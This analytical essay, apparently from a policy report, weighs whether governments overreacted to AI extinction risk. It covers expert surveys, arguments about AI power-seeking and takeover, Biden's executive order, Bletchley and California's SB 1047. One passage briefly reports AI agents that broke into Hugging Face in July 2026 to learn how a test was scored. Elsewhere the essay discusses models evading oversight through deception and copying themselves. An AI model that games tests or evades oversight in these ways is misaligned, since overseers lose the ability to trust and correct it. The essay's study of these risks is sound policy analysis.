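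Grace's team gave random groups of respondents different versions of the main question. One group estimated the chance that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its median answer was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent in a second group, which estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and 5 per cent in a third, which estimated the chance that AI would cause it within 100 years. All the respondents also estimated the chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, again with a median of 5 per cent. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

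The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general extinction question had risen to 10 per cent, with 51 per cent of respondents giving at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent giving at least 25 per cent. The response rate had fallen to 10 per cent. The table's respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its forecasts come from Grace and colleagues and Portfolio. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

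| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5%, or 10% for loss of control |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, or 10% for loss of control |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Ministers at Bletchley could have seen only the first two rows, because the 2023 results came out in January 2024. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general extinction question and 162 answered the one about control. Those answers were enough to show that ordinary AI researchers took the possibility seriously, but not enough to support a precise figure.

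Several researchers have criticized the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that some questions required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, so almost any answer could support alarming conclusions. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes did require that assumption, but the three extinction questions did not, and they produced similar medians. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because nobody had specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell complained that Grace had not invited people who publish at the main AI ethics conferences.

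Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist donors. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents about $50 each, to make the sample less biased.

The low response rate would matter if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best check looks at respondents who had given little or very little thought to machines smarter than people. Worry about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them in, and their median was also 5 per cent.

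The effect of wording is harder to dismiss. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general, because the first is a case of the second. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high, in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents in 2023 also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but not every occupation until 2116, although the two mean nearly the same thing. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace notes that nobody appears to have repeated that result. Even so, the 5 per cent is best read as evidence that many researchers would not rule the danger out.

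Some newspapers also misreported the figure as a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Grace concedes that she does not know how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Some of them wrote in other disasters, such as people surviving but permanently losing power.

### Experts who may have chosen the field out of worry

Some critics suspect that experts on AI risk took up the subject because they were already frightened, which is probably true of many safety specialists. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories and has published 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it recruited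 through its own contacts and mostly people with something to say agreed to talk, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Estimates of the risk can vary greatly depending on who is asked. People who attended a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 per cent before it started, compared with 5 per cent for the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers used a slightly altered version of Grace's question and asked it more than two years later.

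Most of Grace's respondents, however, had chosen to work on AI rather than on its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of this group may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Optimism could push their estimates either way, because someone who expects powerful machines soon may also expect them to be benign. Many AI experts have also had little contact with the main ideas in AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their median estimate therefore comes from people who know the technology well but may never have studied the argument about extinction.

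Few AI researchers rank extinction as their main concern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 participants, experts each picked the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power. A researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about terrorists using chatbots, and Biden's officials ranked their own concerns in roughly that order.

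### What was new in 2023

Defenders of the government response say the release of GPT-4 was evidence of how fast AI was moving, though critics who describe a panic treat it as a vivid event. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a practice version of the American bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. Other researchers later argued that this comparison overstated GPT-4's performance, but the improvement in one generation was still large. A minister who updated her view of AI progress because of these results was not making the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman described, which is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

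AI researchers also changed their forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier. In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier, although Grace's team had kept the question the same. People who build AI are less likely than politicians to be dazzled by a chatbot, so this is decent evidence that they learned something from GPT-4 and its rivals.

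Researchers' estimates of the danger, however, changed little overall. The median answer to the general extinction question was 5 per cent in both years, and the average rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent. These figures should have risen in October 2023 if researchers had been swept up in public fear, or if GPT-4 had been strong evidence that advanced AI would be harder to control. Researchers seem to have learned that powerful machines might arrive sooner, without changing their view of how dangerous those machines would be. Officials who accepted that view had 13 fewer years to prepare.

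The government also heard about a more concrete danger, that AI could help people make biological weapons. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had briefed White House officials on it in 2023. He brought test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and said a chatbot had helped him identify them. The executive order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, which suggests that officials took the subject seriously.

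Critics could say that Casagrande's box of test tubes was a vivid prop that played on his audience's availability heuristic. His demonstration also left out the hardest part, assembling a working virus, which takes laboratory skill that a beginner does not get from a list of ingredients. But officials could at least investigate the claim by having experts question the models, which they could not do with the machines in a film. The briefing therefore gave them a good reason to pay for testing, but a much weaker reason to restrict anything.

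### Why test before the danger is proved

The argument for building a testing body early holds even if officials do not know whether AI is dangerous, as long as testing could give them useful information in time to act on it. A government needs time to create such a body because it has to recruit scarce specialists, persuade companies to give them access and learn which tests are any good. If it waits until a dangerous model appears, it will have to take the developer's word for what the model can do.

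Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do £50 billion of damage, while blocking any model, safe or not, would cost £10 billion in lost benefits. Without a test, ministers should allow the release, because their expected loss is £5 billion, compared with a certain £10 billion if they block it. With a perfect test, they would block the model only if it were dangerous, and the expected loss would fall to £1 billion. The test is therefore worth £4 billion. Even a test that missed half of all dangerous models would be worth £2 billion, twenty times what Britain gave its taskforce.

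The figures are invented, but the example shows why uncertainty favours testing. Testing would be useless if ministers already knew that every model was safe or that every model was dangerous, or if they could not act on the result. The last condition is a weakness in the British case, because the AI Safety Institute depended on companies' cooperation. Its findings could help only if a company chose to act on them or Parliament later passed a law. A test that misses a danger might also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have been careful.

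### The claim that governments did too little

If the danger is serious and the measures were this mild, 2023 may have been an underreaction. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a moderate version of this case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They wrote that companies were moving towards systems that pursue goals on their own, which could lead to large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. They welcomed governments' first steps but thought them inadequate for the rapid progress that many experts expected. They also wrote that safety research was lagging and that existing rules barely dealt with autonomous systems.

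"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a paper published in October 2023, called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethics. It also called on governments to write policies in advance that would take effect when models reached certain abilities. This suits people who are unsure about the future, because strict rules would apply only if the dangerous abilities appeared. But somebody has to measure those abilities reliably, so the approach depends on the testing bodies that governments had only just set up.

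Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a far stronger view, summarised in the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will keep improving past the human level, and that the goals engineers specify in training will stop being the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Engineers also cannot inspect a neural network's plans, because they grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Yudkowsky rejects putting a polite percentage on the danger. Anyone who agrees with him will regard a voluntary testing scheme as almost useless and think the only adequate response is to prevent companies from building such systems.

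Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, feared that the Bletchley summit would make matters worse by locking in a race without regulation. He worried that a meeting of heads of government and AI executives that ended without binding rules would look like permission to carry on. But the companies were already racing before the summit, and it did not prevent anyone from passing a law later. Leahy's fear makes more sense as a warning that politicians would feel they had dealt with the problem.

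The surveys only partly support the claim that governments underreacted. In the 2024 round, 72 per cent of researchers wanted society to give more or much more priority to safety research, which fits the argument of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. But when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a slower pace, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current one. Only 9 per cent wanted it much slower, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The field's opinion therefore does not support a ban, though Yudkowsky can argue that the majority is wrong.

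Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. If so, nobody can know that extinction is nearly certain. To show that it is, Yudkowsky needs an argument strong enough to make up for the lack of measurements.

### Would AI seek power?

The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from the observation that some things are useful whatever you want. Money helps whether you want to travel or feed the poor. Similarly, an AI system with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Critics of the 2023 turn have good reason to examine the argument, because much of the talk of machines taking over depends on it.

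Thorstad works from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's six-step version of the argument for existential risk from AI. The steps are that (1) by 2070 it will be possible to build AI systems that are powerful and can act on their own plans, (2) people will have strong incentives to build them, (3) it will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than ones that merely look attractive to use, (4) some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, (5) they will succeed in disempowering humanity entirely, and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe.

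If each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 26 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six is less than 2 per cent. Two careful people could therefore differ moderately at each step and still disagree about whether extinction is a leading danger or a remote one.

Thorstad attacks the fourth step. He accepts that power would help AI systems achieve many goals, but argues that this doesn't mean they would do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his own aims, he says, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, a wide range of AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He calls this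 claim catastrophic goal pursuit and thinks nobody has established it.

Some researchers have tried to prove a related result mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They defined the power the agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, R is the reward for the state itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over all the reward schemes the agent might have. So an agent has more power when it is better placed to get whatever it might turn out to want.

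Turner and colleagues proved that states that leave more options open tend to give an agent more power. For example, a patient agent might be able to end up in any one of ten permanent outcomes, including being switched off. If we assign ten different rewards to these outcomes at random, being switched off gets the highest reward only one time in ten. The other nine times, the agent does better by staying on.

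Thorstad replies that shuffled rewards tell us little about the rewards a system will have after training. There are many ways for him to harm an old lady crossing the road and few ways to help her, but that does not make him likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected, harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents should now prefer Dreamland. Either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of available options is a poor guide to what an intelligent system will do.

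Thorstad's objection to the less formal arguments is weaker. He notes that engineers no longer have to write goals as crude formulas, because language models understand a great deal about human morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused. But an answer in a chat is poor evidence of how a system behaves when carrying out a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from a model trained on vast amounts of text, and SMARTmania reports that they broke in mainly to find out how a test was scored. The attack fell far short of an attempt to take over the world, so it does not refute Thorstad's main point.

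Citing Sunak's summit and California's SB 1047, he writes that international concern on this scale "should be grounded by a correspondingly strong argument". That is a fair demand of anyone who wants a ban, but it is less persuasive as an objection to the summit, which also discussed people misusing AI, a danger that would remain even if every AI system did what it was told.

Loss of control also does not require a machine that seeks power. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war, and that "we are handing over more and more power to it". A government might find this hard to reverse even if no AI system resisted. Thorstad's criticism therefore weakens the case for halting AI development much more than the case for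 testing models, which costs little and could help show whether he is right.

### Sunak on his own summit

On 12 September 2026 Sunak wrote of the decision to put loss of control on the Bletchley agenda, "I worried it sounded like science fiction. This summer shows it no longer is," according to NDTV. He added that the moment might be far closer than anyone had realised. He wanted governments, especially the American one, to treat advanced AI much as they treat nuclear power and advanced biology. He said they should require independent checks on the safety of AI research, find out how close companies are to AI that can improve itself, and protect the most advanced models from theft.

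Sunak's statement is weak evidence that he was right in 2023. The policy was his most distinctive initiative as prime minister, so he has every reason to remember it as foresight. He is also a paid adviser to Anthropic, and he was supporting its call for a slower pace. His claim that voluntary testing suited 2023 and only later became inadequate is also convenient, since it defends him against critics who think he did too much and those who think he did too little. An admission that he had been wrong would have been stronger evidence, because it would have gone against his interests.

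Part of his account, that he had doubts, matches what he said in October 2023, when he called loss of control one of the most unlikely dangers and told people not to lose sleep over it. But those doubts also show that he did not foresee the events of 2026. He acted on a possibility he thought remote, and whether he was right depends on what was known in 2023 and on the downsides of his measures.

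## What the 2023 measures required and what they cost

Sunak's doubts about his own summit matter less than the scale of the measures he and Biden took, because a small precaution can make sense even against a remote danger. The measures of 2023 and 2024 varied widely in scale. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, while two American senators wanted to require a licence for a model that was already on sale.

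### Biden's order

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long, and about one page covers the duty on developers of large models. A company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and power.

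The order did not require companies to run any tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had written guidance, companies only had to hand over the results of any tests they had already done on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could use tools to influence events, or could copy itself.

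Loss of control comes up twice in these provisions, once in the item about models copying themselves and once in the definition of a dangerous model, which includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with that ability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using it. Testers could look for both behaviours in an existing model, so the two items are much narrower than the fear that machines will take over.

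Congress had passed no law regulating the companies that develop AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department therefore had to present a safety measure as a survey of the defence industry. In its Federal Register notice proposing permanent rules (2024), it reasoned that makers of aircraft, tanks and security software would want to build these models into their products, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. This was an indirect justification for asking whether a model can copy itself. The section of the Act that Commerce cited let officials demand reports and inspect records, but not approve or ban a model.

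Biden used separate emergency powers to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their services to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of those services would also have had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their payments and internet addresses. These rules would probably have created more routine work than the reports required of model developers, since a reseller may have thousands of customers and very few companies train frontier models.

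Most of the order concerned other subjects. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements, which more than 50 federal bodies had to carry out. Only 23, or 15 per cent, concerned safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another 21 were about hiring and keeping AI specialists in the federal government. Others dealt with civil rights, consumer protection, workers, privacy, visas and the government's own use of AI. The order and a later White House memo also made agencies appoint chief AI officers, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

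The Stanford team warned that the requirements varied greatly in scale. A simple count gives a notice about visas the same weight as a demand for a company's test results. The deadlines suggest different priorities. Ninety per cent of the tasks in the safety section had deadlines, compared with half of those on workers and privacy. The team had found that, under earlier orders, agencies were more likely to complete tasks with deadlines. Critics who say that catastrophic risk crowded out present harms could reasonably cite this difference, although officials may also have found it harder to set a deadline for protecting privacy than for writing a report on weapons.

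### The price of a report

The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, and proposed permanent rules that September. A company planning a training run above the threshold in the next six months would have to notify the department each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

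The department estimated that all of this would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million a year.

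The estimate probably leaves out some of the burden, such as lawyers' time checking answers and executives' worry about leaks. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A file describing how every leading laboratory protects its models would be very useful to a spy. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be only a tenth of the cost of one $100 million training run.

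Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, Castro's think tank. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but how much this matters depends on what happens to a model that exceeds a threshold. The developer of a harmless model that does so only has to fill in a form, whereas a licensing law could keep a useful product off the market for months.

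### Bletchley and the institutes

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government for the countries at the summit, addresses present harms before catastrophic ones. It acknowledges that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice and posed significant risks there, and it calls fairness, privacy, human rights and the reduction of bias "critically important". It then warns that people could misuse frontier models and that the models could fail to do what people intend. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

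However, the governments' programme of future work covered only frontier AI. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to develop national policies to deal with them. On discrimination and privacy, they welcomed work going on elsewhere. The campaigners who wrote to Sunak before the summit were therefore right about the agenda, although the declaration did acknowledge present harms.

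The declaration contains no deadlines, budgets or penalties. Its signatories "encourage" companies to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous abilities, and they say countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Apart from the expense of holding the meeting, the declaration seems to have cost companies and taxpayers nothing.

The safety institutes did cost money. Sunak's ministers told the UK Parliament that the British institute would build the state's own capacity to test AI and research its safety. It grew out of the taskforce that had received £100 million. It had no legal power to demand a model, so companies could decline testing. Taxpayers bore nearly all of the cost, and companies that took part mainly contributed staff time.

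The American institute was part of NIST, which writes standards but has no power to punish companies that ignore them. California's legislators would have given the institute's guidance more force with a bill requiring the state's rules for auditing AI developers to be consistent with what the institute and NIST recommended.

### A licence for GPT-4

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that covered technology. In 2023 they published a one-page framework, available from Blumenthal's office, for a much stronger law. The law would have created an independent body to license companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or used AI in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have had to test its models before release, manage their risks, control how it used data and report serious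 incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have faced strict rules on conflicts of interest.

The senators set no compute threshold and gave GPT-4 as their example of a model that needed a licence. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and other companies were already building products on it. The framework would therefore have covered models in everyday use, whereas Biden's 10^26 threshold was set above almost everything on the market. It could also have covered a small company selling facial recognition software, however little computing power the company used.

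Much of the framework addressed harms other than catastrophe. The senators wanted to ban sexual deepfakes of real people, give anyone affected by an automated decision the right to a human review, and let victims sue AI companies for breaches of privacy and civil rights. The framework included many of the measures requested by critics who accuse governments of ignoring present harms, along with a licence that Raji and others thought would entrench monopolies.

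The framework included no budget or estimate of what licences would cost. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Congress never adopted the framework. When the two senators introduced a bill in 2025, they dropped the GPT-4 example and used Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer who released a model without taking part in the evaluation programme would pay $1 million for every day the model was in use.

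### California's $100 million line

SB 1047, which California legislators introduced in February 2024, came closest to becoming a binding law on catastrophic risk. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered one, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

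The dollar figure would have kept the bill from covering small firms as computing got cheaper, because the bill would no longer have applied to a training run once its price fell below $100 million. State officials could have changed the number of operations starting in 2027, but the dollar figure would have risen only with inflation. *Guide to SB 1047*, on the blog thezvi, stressed that legislators would have to pass another law to change the dollar figure. But the bill would also have stopped covering dangerous models if they became cheap to train.

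Legislators had also narrowed the bill by then. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier, broader definition that could cover models below the compute threshold. By the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the bill, the definition included only models that cost more than $100 million.

The bill defined "critical harm" as one of the following, if an AI model caused it or materially helped to cause it:

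- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The third item is a practical version of loss of control, because a court could apply it without deciding whether a machine wanted power. The bill excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which answers the common objection that a chatbot only repeats what is already in a library.

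Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, and could not punish employees who alerted the authorities.

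Under SB 1047, if a violation caused injury or damage, or threatened public safety, the state could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained on $100 million of computing power, that would be up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to stop the violation. Developers would decide for themselves whether a release was reasonably safe, without needing a state official's approval. This duty to take care, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, was much less demanding than the licence Blumenthal and Hawley wanted.

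California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system for anything risky.

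Addressing these complaints would have required different changes to the bill. Covering small models would have bound many more companies, while covering only risky uses would have missed a model that was dangerous because of what it could do for anyone who obtained it. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He vetoed the bill because he thought it was badly targeted, so the veto gives little support to the view that concern about catastrophe is a panic.

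### Innovation and open models

Critics said these measures would chill innovation by scaring companies away from useful work. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, made this argument against SB 1047. Newsom shared the concern and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can measure its effect on investment or research. Biden's reporting duty did take effect, but with at most 15 companies above the thresholds and trivial paperwork, it is hard to see how it could have stopped a project. Companies may also have reacted to rules they expected, since investors in 2024 could imagine a threshold falling or a report turning into a licence. But anyone can say that about any rule, and the claim needs evidence of a model that somebody delayed or a company that moved away.

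For open models, Biden's order required only a public consultation and a report with recommendations. It did not restrict them, and it mentioned their "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as their security risks.

SB 1047 went further. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported, so a company that published a model did not have to recall every copy. But the duty to take reasonable care also covered copies held by others, including some they had modified. Before publishing a model, a developer would have to consider what a stranger might do after removing its safeguards. Since nobody can withdraw a published model, developers who publish their models would find this standard harder to meet than those who don't.

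This would have affected few developers directly, since almost nobody publishes a model that cost more than $100 million to train. It might have affected many more indirectly. A start-up that builds on a large company's free model could lose access to later versions if the company's lawyers decided that publishing them was too risky. Whether that loss would have been justified depends on the model. Publishing one that could guide a beginner through making a weapon would be reckless, and the bill was meant for models like that.

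### How much good would they need to do?

A measure repays its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of the loss it is meant to prevent by at least its annual cost divided by the size of that loss. For a testing institute, the annual cost is Britain's £100 million, treated as one year's budget. For a licensing regime, if each year's new models are worth £20 billion a year more to British users than the models they replace, and officials take three months to approve them, users lose a quarter of £20 billion, or £5 billion, every year. The £20 billion and the three months are invented.

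| Loss to prevent | Cut in yearly chance that repays the institute | Cut that repays the licence |
|---|---|---|
| £500 million | 20 percentage points | impossible |
| £50 billion | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| £1 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |

The first row uses a loss close to California's minimum for critical harm, and neither measure does well at that level. An institute that existed only to prevent £500 million cyberattacks would be a poor investment unless such attacks were common. The case for the institute depends on preventing much larger disasters.

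An institute with no legal powers has to succeed at several steps to achieve even those small percentages. Suppose the chance of a £1 trillion disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, so the expected loss is £1 billion a year. If the institute sees half of the relevant models, notices half of the dangers in them, and persuades companies to fix half of what it finds, it removes an eighth of the risk. That is worth £125 million a year, slightly more than the institute costs. If companies fixed only a quarter of what it found, its work would be worth about £62 million a year, less than it costs. A law giving it access to every model would double the value of its work without delaying any releases.

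The licence does much worse under the same assumptions. Even if it removed the risk completely, it would save £1 billion a year but cost £5 billion. Officials would have to approve each model within about 18 days for the licence to be worthwhile.

Including the risk of extinction changes the result. If the government values each of Britain's 68 million lives at £2 million, and ignores people abroad and people not yet born, extinction would be a loss of £136 trillion. In the forecasting tournament of late 2022, the forecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, or about 0.005 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The expected loss is then about £6.7 billion a year, and the licence would have to remove three-quarters of the risk to cover its cost. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about £53 billion a year, so the licence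 would cover its cost by removing less than a tenth of the risk.

To justify its cost, the institute would need to remove 1.5 per cent of the danger on the forecasters' figure and 0.2 per cent on the experts'. Their disagreement could therefore decide whether a licence is worth having, but it makes little difference to the case for an institute. Narayanan and Kapoor would call both medians guesses, which is a good reason to prefer a policy that does not depend on which is right. This calculation does not prove that the institute removed even 0.2 per cent of the danger. A sceptic who thinks its tests are useless, or that the chance of extinction is thousands of times lower, can do the same sum and reject the institute.

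The calculation leaves out several things, some of which count heavily against licences. Britain can license only what companies sell in Britain, and American firms build most of the leading models, so a British licence could hardly remove three-quarters of the world's danger. It might only delay new products for British users. A delay can also lead to deaths if a new model would have helped doctors or drug researchers, and a licence requirement may keep a competitor from ever releasing its products.

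Other omitted effects are benefits of the measures. A tester looking for catastrophic flaws will also find ordinary ones, and an institute's reports can help other governments that paid nothing for them. Hospitals and banks may adopt AI sooner if tests reassure them, which would offset some of the loss from any delay.

The calculation also includes only the institute's £100 million. The institute needs people who understand frontier models, and there were few of them in 2023. Some of its staff would otherwise have been making models safer inside AI companies, and the calculation leaves out the loss of that work.

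## The retreat of 2025 and the partial return of 2026

Comparing a measure's costs and benefits assumes that it lasts long enough to do some good. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rules. Over the following year, the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and American officials tried to stop the states from regulating AI. But in June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models before release. By the end of November, a British prime minister was again warning MPs about losing control of AI.

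### What governments gave up

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Much of the programme covered investment, jobs and practical uses. The international report on AI safety that governments had commissioned after Bletchley had come out less than two weeks earlier, but safety was now one subject among many. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. President Emmanuel Macron urged the European Union to simplify its rules, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk was missing out.

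Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Their refusal is weak evidence of how they viewed extinction risk, because the statement mostly concerned access to AI, sustainability, jobs and market concentration. British officials complained that it did too little about global governance and national security. A government that cared more about catastrophic risk than the signatories did could have refused for the same reason.

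That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Observers took this to mean its staff would not work on subjects such as algorithmic bias. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

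The longest fight was over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so on 11 December Trump directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.

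The administration also pressured its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had proposed safety rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent before White House officials wrote to the leader of the state Senate in February 2026, calling it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

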